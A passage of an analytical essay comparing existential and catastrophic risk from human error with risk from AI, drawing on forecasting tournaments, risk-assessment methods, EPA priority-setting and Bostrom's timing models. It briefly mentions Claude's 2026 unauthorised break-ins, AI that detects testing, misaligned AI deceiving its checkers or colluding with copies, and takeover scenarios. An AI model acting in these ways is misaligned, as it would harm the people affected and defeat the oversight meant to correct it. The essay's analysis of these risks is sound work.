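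Neither answer can be used to work out how much of the risk is human error. The 9% combines error and malice, since an engineered pandemic could start with a laboratory escape or an attack, and it includes climate change, which fits neither category well. The unforeseen risks can't be sorted because nobody knows what they are. According to Aird, Ord's "other human-made risks" covers dystopian societies, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, radical scientific experiments and aliens, though aliens aren't human-made.

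It isn't clear what the 10% for AI covers either. Ord writes mostly about misalignment but also mentions misuse and a gradual handover of power to AI. Aird couldn't tell whether the estimate included those two threats, or catastrophic mistakes by an AI that was trying to do what its operators wanted. If it includes misuse, some of the risk attributed to AI comes from human malice.

The probabilities in the table add up to about 19%, more than Ord's total of 1 in 6 (about 17%). Rounding could explain the difference, but adding also overstates the total risk when two of the disasters could happen in the same century. If the hazards were independent, the total would be about 18%.

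A survey of 46 experts on biology and biosecurity by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit that studies forecasting, gives a clearer example of overlap. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities. Such an epidemic would presumably fall under pandemics in Ord's table, which would not show AI's role. By the experts' figures, however, removing those AI capabilities would eliminate 80% of the higher risk, and removing the people who released the pathogen would eliminate all of it. The two shares add up to more than 100%, as they did for the accidents that needed both a slip and a software fault.

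Ord's total also assumes that humanity will recognise the importance of existential risk and take significant steps to reduce it. He thought the risk would be about twice as high under business as usual. In that sense, people's failure to respond could account for half of the higher risk, even though much of it would come from AI.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Ord's estimates are one person's judgment, and FRI wanted estimates from a larger group that had debated the risks. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 89 *superforecasters*, who had a record of accurate forecasts about the near future, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and existential risk in general. They first made their own forecasts, then worked in teams, read each other's reasons and tried to change each other's minds.

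Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, explains that for questions beyond 2030 the organisers instead rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. They also gave prizes for good written explanations of their forecasts.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. These are the median forecasts for 2100:

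| Hazard | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

For each hazard, the experts are specialists in that hazard. The bottom row comes from a separate question about all causes together. Superforecasters' medians for the individual causes of extinction add up to less than half of their 1% total. Medians don't have to add up to the total, but the superforecasters may also have been worried about causes they weren't asked about, as Ord was.

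The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The arguments in Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* help explain the difference. A nuclear war would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and people on remote Pacific islands or in the Arctic might survive. The forecasters also disagreed about nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Some thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global war would.

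If AI again counts as a machine risk, and nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens as human risks, the superforecasters consider people the greater risk for catastrophe and AI the greater risk for extinction. They put the risk of catastrophe at 4.8% from people and 2.13% from AI, but they rate extinction from AI about four and a half times as likely as extinction from people. The experts consider AI the greater risk for both outcomes, slightly for catastrophe and by about a factor of two for extinction. Cerf and Waytz's phrase "threat to humanity" could mean either outcome.

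The nuclear questions don't distinguish error from malice. They covered "incidents involving nuclear weapons", so a planned attack, a launch after a false alarm and a terrorist bomb would all count. The organisers left out accidental detonations because their experts didn't think such a detonation could plausibly cause a catastrophe.

Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports how many biological events killing at least 1,000 people each the XPT participants expected by 2050. The median biorisk expert expected 0.5 laboratory escapes and 3.4 attacks with biological weapons, about two by private groups or individuals and 1.4 by states. The median superforecaster expected 0.68 escapes and two attacks. If a pathogen's origin was uncertain, a panel would estimate the probability of each source, and a 30% chance of a laboratory escape would add 0.3 to the number of escapes.

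Both groups therefore expected more attacks than accidents, which fits poorly with Torres's view that error is the greater danger. But every event above the threshold counts the same, so this isn't a fair comparison of harm. One laboratory escape that started a pandemic could kill more people than all the attacks combined, and the median expert expected no attack to kill 100,000 people.

The small number of experts is another weakness. Thirty AI experts and 13 nuclear experts answered the main questions. Eight of the original 14 biorisk experts were graduate students, and only seven of the 14 answered the final survey on biological catastrophe and extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited some experts through organisations that work on existential risk. A reader of its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup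 of effective altruists, a movement that takes these risks unusually seriously, compared with 9% of superforecasters. People who already worry about extinction are more likely to make a career of studying it, so we can't tell how much of the experts' pessimism comes from what they know.

### Four months of argument

The tournament paid participants to persuade each other, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views. The two groups still disagreed most about AI.

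Some participants blamed the format. Replies to their comments might take a week or more, by which time one participant had forgotten the details. Another wished they had set up calls. The commenter who analysed the dropout rates noted that 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. But better conditions don't seem to be enough to produce agreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find questions that would change their minds by 2030. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, about 170 times the sceptical group's estimate of 0.12%.

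Forecasters did converge in a later Forecasting Research Institute study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The organisation Active Site had run a randomised trial of whether language models helped novices do molecular biology in a laboratory. After respondents saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts, their forecasts of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range. This suggests that people can agree when they have evidence that bears directly on the question, but no similar trial can show whether a superhuman AI would wipe out humanity.

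The way organisers ask for a forecast can affect it more than the evidence does. In FRI's survey of the public, people who answered with odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered with percentages. An FRI employee told concerned readers that experts and superforecasters were probably less affected, since experts had thought about the risks before and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would be large compared with the gap between experts' and superforecasters' estimates.

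### How the short-term forecasts turned out

The tournament also included questions with earlier deadlines, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* shows that superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three on AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

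The other questions don't support the conclusion that the experts are also right about extinction. Participants were too optimistic about green technology, and experts did worse than superforecasters on the cost of clean hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple formula that assumed current trends would continue. FRI found no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk.

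Hadshar reports that, in a survey after the tournament, participants gave estimates on the assumption that artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI that could cheaply replace any human worker, would arrive by 2070. Superforecasters' estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The two groups' estimates for extinction by 2200 were much closer, at 3% and 7%. Someone who now expects such AI well before 2070 should use the higher figures from whichever group they trust, even if they haven't changed their mind about how dangerous it would be.

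### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer work tends to look at one hazard at a time, but ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review covers several. The evidence in it is strongest for the smallest risks, and the largest estimates rest mainly on opinion. For natural hazards, researchers can use the long survival of humans and their ancestors to put the yearly chance of extinction below 1 in 870,000, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of extinction. For engineered pathogens, the review cites both Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 and other researchers' judgement that the risk is "extremely low".

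For AI, ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published on AI. Depending on how the question was worded, between 37.8% and 51.4% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The worry is therefore common among these researchers, but they may know little about nuclear war or pandemics, and they weren't asked to compare the hazards.

Every year the World Economic Forum, which organises the Davos meetings, asks political and business leaders and other experts to compare global risks. Beard and colleagues describe a long shift in these surveys from outside threats such as terrorism towards dangers that people create through poor governance and short-term thinking. In the 2026 survey, harmful outcomes of AI ranked 30th among risks over the next two years and fifth over the next ten. These rankings reflect how severe respondents expect each risk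 to be, so they can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe.

Some surveys are more useful because they ask what would reduce the risk. In *Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk*, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters predicted the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 and how much particular policies would change it. A similar survey about human error might ask how much the risk would fall if leaders had ten more minutes to check an alarm. People could answer without agreeing on what counts as human error.

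### Judging the methods

How accurate an estimate has to be depends on its purpose. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, distinguish three uses. An insurer who wants to predict losses needs an accurate probability. Somebody choosing between two dangers may only need to know which is more likely. People trying to cooperate may only need an upper or lower limit that they all accept. Comparing the risk from people with the risk from AI is the second use, but Ord's estimates of 10% and 9% are too close together and too uncertain to support even a ranking.

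Beard and Rowe extended this work with James Fox in a 2020 article in the journal *Futures*. They judged the available methods by their rigour, how well they handle uncertainty, how easily researchers with few resources can use them, and how useful they are for communication and policy. They found no single best method. Their main complaint was that researchers on existential risk often repeat numbers from poor applications of a method when better ones exist.

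Seth Baum, who worked on the nuclear fault tree with Barrett, published a reply in the same journal that year. He found that the easiest methods generally give the worst results. Asking somebody for a number takes minutes, while a fault tree can take months but shows which step to argue about. Baum also thought that analysts should quantify a risk when the number would help somebody make a decision, since not every decision depends on the probability. For example, there is little need to work out whether human error or AI poses the larger risk before adopting a cheap safeguard that reduces both.

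The tournament has one advantage over Ord's table, because a median of many people's forecasts is usually more accurate than a typical individual's, as FRI found for its short-term questions. But a median can hide enormous disagreement. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* shows a survey in which AI experts' estimates of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Before the tournament began, some of its organisers warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) that forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and short-term events that are good indicators of long-term outcomes are hard to find.

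Official assessments have the same gap as the academic ones. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), produced after Congress required one by law, covers asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and AI. It treats AI partly as something that could make the other hazards worse. This approach is sensible, but it makes it even harder to tell how much danger comes from AI and how much from people.

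### When the analysis itself is wrong

Analysts make mistakes too, and for very small risks these can matter more than the hazard. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that an expert who calculates a probability really gives the probability on the condition that the calculation is sound. The overall probability of a disaster X is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

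where A means that the argument is sound, and P(X | A) is the chance of the disaster if it is.

Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the Earth. Suppose also that there is a one in 1,000 chance they have made a serious mistake, and that if they have, the chance of disaster is one in 10,000. The possible mistake adds a risk of 0.001 × 0.0001, or one in ten million, to the roughly one in a billion from the case where the calculation is sound. The total is about 100 times the physicists' estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they are wrong.

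The scientists behind Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, made such a mistake. They expected an explosion of about six megatons because they assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. In fact the lithium added a great deal to the explosion, which reached 15 megatons and spread fallout over inhabited islands.

The formula requires an estimate of how likely the disaster is if the argument fails, which may be harder to find than the original number. That likelihood can also be low, so the formula doesn't show that every tiny risk is large. For example, even if a calculation about asteroids contains a mistake, the risk can't be very high, because no asteroid has wiped out humanity so far.

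The formula also matters less for large estimates. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake barely changes Ord's 10% for AI, and a more likely mistake could mean the true risk is higher or lower. The formula matters more for the superforecasters' estimate that AI had a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction by 2030. If their reasoning had a 1% chance of being unsound, and the risk in that case was 1 in 1,000, the overall risk was about 11 in a million.

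Human error can also inflate estimates. In a 2016 report, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and its partners put the chance of human extinction within a century at 9.5%. They had to qualify this within days, after a mathematician reviewed the calculations, as Cook (2016) recounts in *What is the chance of human extinction in the next hundred years?* The figure came from a British government review of the economics of climate change, which had assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year to decide how much weight to give future generations. Over a century, that comes to 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%. The arithmetic was correct, but the 0.1% was a convenient assumption that nobody had estimated from evidence. Rowe and Beard warn about this kind of reuse, in which a number made for one purpose is used for another.

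### From a mechanism to a probability

Another mistake is to treat a plausible story about how a disaster could happen as evidence that it probably will. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examine how AI could lead to extinction, irreversible collapse or a permanent loss of human control, but deliberately give no probability. Experiments can show that AI systems fail in particular ways, for example when conditions differ from those in training, but the frequency of such failures isn't enough on its own to estimate how likely extinction is.

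In their account of a typical disaster, an AI does something hazardous, this has serious effects in the real world, the effects spread widely, people fail to stop them, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and humanity can't recover. Each step needs its own evidence. Claude's break-ins in 2026 show that an AI can take harmful actions in real systems without authorisation. They provide little evidence about whether such harm could spread worldwide, and none about whether humanity could recover.

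The missing steps can greatly change an estimate of catastrophe. Suppose four of them remain uncertain. If each has a 50% chance of happening once the previous ones have, the chance that all four happen is about 6%. If each has a 5% chance, it is about 0.0006%, or 10,000 times lower. Two people could therefore agree on all the evidence about how AI systems fail and still disagree as widely as the two sides in FRI's collaboration.

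Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also make a risk look too small. A misaligned AI capable enough to spread might also be good at preventing people from stopping it, so the later steps would be much more likely once the earlier ones had happened. There may be several routes to the same disaster, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn against forcing them all into one formula. For instance, without any sudden catastrophe, people might gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they could never take them back.

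Linking human error to catastrophe requires the same step-by-step argument. Even if a false alarm like Petrov's started a nuclear war, the war would be unlikely to cause extinction directly, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh, though it would leave the survivors much less able to deal with other threats.

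## From the size of a risk to its priority

Suppose experts agreed that human error had a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe this century and AI had a 2% chance. A government with $100 million to spend still wouldn't know which to work on, because it would also need to know how much of each risk the money would remove.

### What the next $100 million buys

The benefit of a programme is the size of the risk multiplied by the fraction of it that the programme removes. If $100 million of training and better procedures would remove 1/200 of the 6% risk from human error, it would reduce that risk by 0.03 percentage points. If the same money spent on AI safety would remove 1/20 of the 2% risk from AI, the reduction would be 0.1 percentage points, more than three times as large, even though the AI risk is smaller. These fractions are invented, and others would reverse the result.

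The fraction removed usually shrinks as spending grows, because people tend to do the cheapest and most effective things first. If a second $100 million for AI safety removed only a hundredth of the remaining 1.9%, the benefit would be 0.019 percentage points. That money would then reduce risk more if spent on human error, so the best budget often funds both.

The size of a risk depends on how bad the outcome would be as well as how likely it is. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on risk assessment, argues that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to investigate an unlikely disaster, but not yet a reason to spend heavily on preventing it, since the available programmes might remove almost none of the risk.

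### How the EPA ranked its problems

Governments have tried to set priorities by comparing risks. In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published *Unfinished Business*, in which about 75 of its managers and experts compared 31 environmental problems. They ranked the problems separately for cancer, other health effects, ecological damage and "welfare" effects such as damage to materials, and did not try to combine the four rankings. Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, compared these rankings with opinion polls from 1984 to 1986 (EPA 1987).

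| Problem | Public's rank out of 15 | EPA experts' view |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical waste disposal | 1 | Medium to low risk |
| Chemical plant accidents | 3 | Medium to low, or mixed |
| Pesticides in food | 7 | High to medium risk |
| Indoor air pollution | 10 | High health risk |
| Chemicals in consumer products | 11 | High health risk |
| Global warming | 15 | High ecological and welfare risk, low health risk |

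The experts and the public disagreed partly because the experts had data that most people had never seen. But the two groups were also answering different questions. The experts estimated total harm across the country, and few people live close enough to a waste site for it to affect them directly. The public seemed to know this. In the polls, 76% called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" problem, but only 16% thought toxic waste was near enough to their homes to threaten their health. Allen thought people also cared about whether a risk was familiar, voluntary and under their control, and whether somebody was to blame. These are reasonable concerns that a count of illnesses leaves out.

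The EPA's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched its experts' rankings. *Reducing Risk* (1990), a report by the agency's outside scientific advisers, found little correlation between the resources the agency gave a problem and the risk it posed. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, repeated the finding. The report's first recommendation was to set priorities by "opportunities for the greatest risk reduction", which is the same as the rule above.

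Ranking risks by size doesn't identify opportunities to reduce them. The EPA's experts ranked the risk that remained after existing controls, so a problem could rank low because the controls were working. Cutting the budget for every low-ranked problem might bring some of those risks back. Likewise, the remaining risk from human error in aviation or nuclear power is small partly because so many people work on reducing it.

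### Dread and unfamiliarity

Slovic (2012), in *The perception gap*, describes a similar disagreement about radiation. Surveys consistently show that the public considers nuclear power and nuclear waste high risks, and medical X-rays and natural radon gas much lower ones. Most radiation experts see less risk than the public does in nuclear power and waste, and more in X-rays and radon. The public's reaction to radiation depends on its source and, among other things, on whether people trust whoever manages it.

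Slovic and his colleagues had been studying such judgements since the 1970s. They found that two qualities explain much of how people rate a hazard. One is dread, which is strongest when a hazard seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and imposed on people. The other is unfamiliarity, which is greatest when a hazard is new and poorly understood. When researchers repeated the original survey almost 40 years later, people ranked the hazards in nearly the same order, and dread had more influence than before.

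An AI takeover is frightening and unfamiliar, while a driver looking at a phone is neither, so people may overrate the danger from AI and underrate mistakes that kill a few people at a time. This supports Cerf and Waytz's argument.

The history of global warming suggests the opposite. It came last in the polls of the 1980s, which Allen attributed to its distant, hard-to-imagine effects, its diffuse causes, and most people's limited knowledge of it. An AI catastrophe is also hard to imagine. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes several psychological barriers to concern about extinction from AI. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between the scenario and their own lives. Public concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, and the paper reports that tests of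 actual messages on 1,063 people supported this. The paper looks for messages that mobilise the public, so it can't show how worried people ought to be.

These biases are a reason to distrust gut feelings about AI, whether alarm or indifference, but they don't show how far to correct those feelings. Radiation experts can measure doses and compare them with illness. Nobody can do the equivalent for an AI takeover, and AI experts may be influenced by dread themselves.

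### When AI reduces human error

So far the two risks have been separate, but Cerf and Waytz want to use AI to reduce human error, so more of one might mean less of the other. Let *h* be the yearly risk of catastrophe from human error without AI, *r* the share of that risk that AI removes, and *a* the yearly risk that AI adds. The total is then approximately

h(1 − r) + a

Without AI the total would be *h*, so AI lowers it only if *rh* is greater than *a*.

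The median estimate by Barrett and colleagues for inadvertent nuclear war, 0.9% a year, can serve as *h*. If AI helped officers recognise false alarms and removed a third of this risk, the world would be safer as long as AI added less than 0.3 percentage points of new risk a year. If it removed only a twentieth, that limit would fall to 0.045 points. The reduction, *r*, could even be negative if leaders trusted bad advice from AI and made more mistakes than before.

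The comparison requires an estimate of the human risk in a world without AI, which the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did not ask its superforecasters to give. They put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at about 4.8% from nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens and 2.13% from AI. If these were *h* and *a* for the whole period, and all the nuclear and pathogen risk were human error, AI would have to remove 44% of the human risk to break even. But the superforecasters were predicting the real future, in which people will use AI, so their 4.8% is presumably the risk that remains after AI has reduced or increased it. On that reading, AI breaks even if the human risk would otherwise have been 6.93%, which means removing 31% of it.

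The formula also requires *h* and *a* to measure the same harm. Driverless taxis may save thousands of lives, but this doesn't offset a risk of extinction unless somebody decides how much extra risk is acceptable to save that many lives.

"AI" also covers very different systems. Software that compares radar tracks with satellite images might prevent much human error and add little risk. A general-purpose system that plans and acts on its own might account for most of *a*. A government would then do best to adopt the software and delay adopting the general-purpose system. It is unclear how far anyone can separate the two, since the same models increasingly do both jobs.

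### Risks that accumulate and risks met once

The formula treats every risk as a yearly one. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk, which EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains. A *state risk* accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is more time for it to happen. A *step risk* comes from the transition to a new condition, and a longer transition doesn't generally make it larger. The creation of superintelligence is perhaps the clearest example.

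Much of the danger from human error is a state risk. As long as countries keep missiles on alert, each year brings another chance of a mistaken launch. Delaying advanced AI prolongs that exposure if the AI would have ended it, but also gives researchers time to make the transition safer.

Suppose the risk of extinction from everything except AI is 0.2% a year, and an aligned superintelligence would end it. Launching the superintelligence today has a 10% chance of causing extinction, and each year of safety work cuts the remaining launch risk by a tenth. If people launch now, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving. If they wait a year, the chance is 0.998 × 0.91, or 90.8%. Each further year of waiting raises the chance of survival until the launch risk falls just below 2%, which takes 16 years. Humanity's overall chance of survival is then about 95%.

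The result depends mainly on how fast safety improves. If a year of work removed only 1% of the launch risk, waiting a year would give 0.998 × 0.901, or 89.9%, and launching at once would be better. The break-even rate is about 1.8% a year.

The best wait before launching AI also depends on the background risk. If better checks on human error halved that risk to 0.1%, the best wait would rise from 16 years to 22, because waiting would be less dangerous. But the best launch date for whoever makes the decision may differ from the best date for humanity. A ruler who saw a 1% yearly chance of being overthrown, and cared about that as much as about extinction, would want to launch after only one year.

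### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

In 2014 Bostrom thought the state risks of a world without advanced AI were low compared with the step risk from AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online discussion of his book, this was a big reason he considered fast progress in computer hardware broadly undesirable.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is much more favourable to speed. It considers only the interests of people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Refusing is also dangerous, because the disease will eventually kill the patient.

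His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, launching it increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on how much medicine extends life. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the threshold would fall to 33%.

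When Bostrom assumes that safety improves with waiting, he finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the launch risk is very high and progress is slow. The example above shows why his answer differs from one based on extinction. Forty years of remaining life corresponds to a risk of death of roughly 2.5% a year. If that replaces the 0.2% background risk, waiting a year gives a 0.975 × 0.91, or 88.7%, chance of survival, which is worse than the 90% from launching now. The best wait therefore falls from 16 years to none, even though the AI is as dangerous as before.

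In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best course is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. The models assume that safety work goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. This assumption is plausible for faults that tests can reveal, but less so if the system can tell when it is being tested. Bostrom also notes that a pause could backfire if it comes too early, moves the work to less careful countries or to the military, or lets computing power build up so that progress is sudden when the pause ends.

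In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that the calculation leaves out most of what is at stake. It gives no weight to future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work helped make them central to the case against extinction. Bostrom acknowledges this in his preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he says he had planned an analysis from the standpoint of existential risk but that it might never get done. Haggstrom regards such disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion. The omission matters either way, because by Bostrom's own account his 2003 work showed that very long delays could in theory be best if they reduced existential risk and future people counted.

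Haggstrom also doubts the model's assumptions about what people want. He thinks the average person would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. This is a guess, and Bostrom does allow for people who dislike gambling with their lives, which makes the best delay somewhat longer. But Haggstrom also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. That demand doesn't depend on his guess, and Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. Waiting also exposes people, especially those who are old or ill, to a risk they may not have accepted, but they would face that risk even if nobody had ever thought of building AI.

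### Whether attention to one danger starves another

Cerf and Waytz also argue that human error should take priority because alarm about AI draws attention away from it. They cite a 2023 study by Sisco and colleagues, according to which people have a "finite pool of attention", so attending to one threat leaves less for others.

That study used climate change during the Covid-19 pandemic to distinguish a limited pool of attention from a limited pool of worry. People paid less attention to climate change as the pandemic took hold, but they did not generally worry less about it. This gives Cerf and Waytz some support, though a pandemic that closes schools and offices is a much bigger interruption than an open letter about AI.

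A more common version of the complaint concerns AI alone. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, among others, argued that talk of an AI apocalypse distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. The headlines about catastrophic risk made their readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms.

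This is good evidence against the simplest form of the complaint, that one fear pushes out another. It is weaker evidence about politics, because reading a few headlines is different from following years of news coverage, and a legislature can run out of time for hearings even if its members worry about every risk. Hoes is suitably cautious, saying in an account by the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

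Swoboda and colleagues look for effects beyond public opinion. They take the complaint to be that talk of existential risk increases investment and hype, gives technology executives too much influence, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to focus legislation on the future too. They find little evidence for any of this. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

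They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone concerned with present harms might prioritize cleaning biased and abusive material out of training data, while someone concerned with takeover might consider it ineffective. Attention to present harms grew or held steady, but their evidence doesn't rule out that it would have grown faster if fewer people had been talking about extinction. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

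None of this quite tests Cerf and Waytz's version. The survey experiments compared fears about AI with each other and did not cover dangers that involve no AI. Researchers could test it by showing people headlines about extinction from AI and then asking how much they would spend on preventing laboratory leaks or checking nuclear alarms. The closest evidence so far is the finding about climate change and Covid-19, which is only loosely related.

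### Measures that reduce both risks

Some safeguards work against an error whether a person or a machine makes it, so a government doesn't always have to choose between the two risks.

| Measure | Effect on human error | Effect on AI failure |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check before an irreversible action | Catches slips and false alarms | Catches wrong outputs, unless the checker shares the system's faults |
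| Reporting of incidents and near misses | Reveals bad procedures and confusing equipment | Reveals faults in every copy, unless the system hides them |
| More time for decisions | Lets leaders confirm an alarm | Lets people notice and stop a faulty system |
| Training, rest and clearer controls | Reduces mistakes directly | Little, except among people who supervise AI |
| Alignment research | Little | Reduces misalignment directly |

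The measures that help with both human error and AI risk are also fairly uncontroversial. People who agree with Cerf and Waytz and people who expect a misaligned superintelligence could all support giving leaders ten more minutes to check a warning.

General safeguards work less well against a capable misaligned AI, which might deceive whoever checks its work and could act faster than any committee. If the checker is another copy of the same model, the two may cooperate. Alignment research is therefore hard to replace, however good the safeguards are. But this research can also make misuse easier.

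A shared safeguard doesn't automatically rank first under the priority rule either. In the opening example, suppose $100 million spent on a national system for reporting incidents removed a hundredth of each risk. The benefit would be 0.06 points from human error and 0.02 from AI, or 0.08 in all. That is more than the 0.03 from training but less than the 0.1 from AI safety research. But the 0.1 depends on the research removing a twentieth of the risk from AI, which is very hard to know in advance. If the research removed only a fiftieth, its benefit would be 0.04 points, and the reporting system would be the best of the three.
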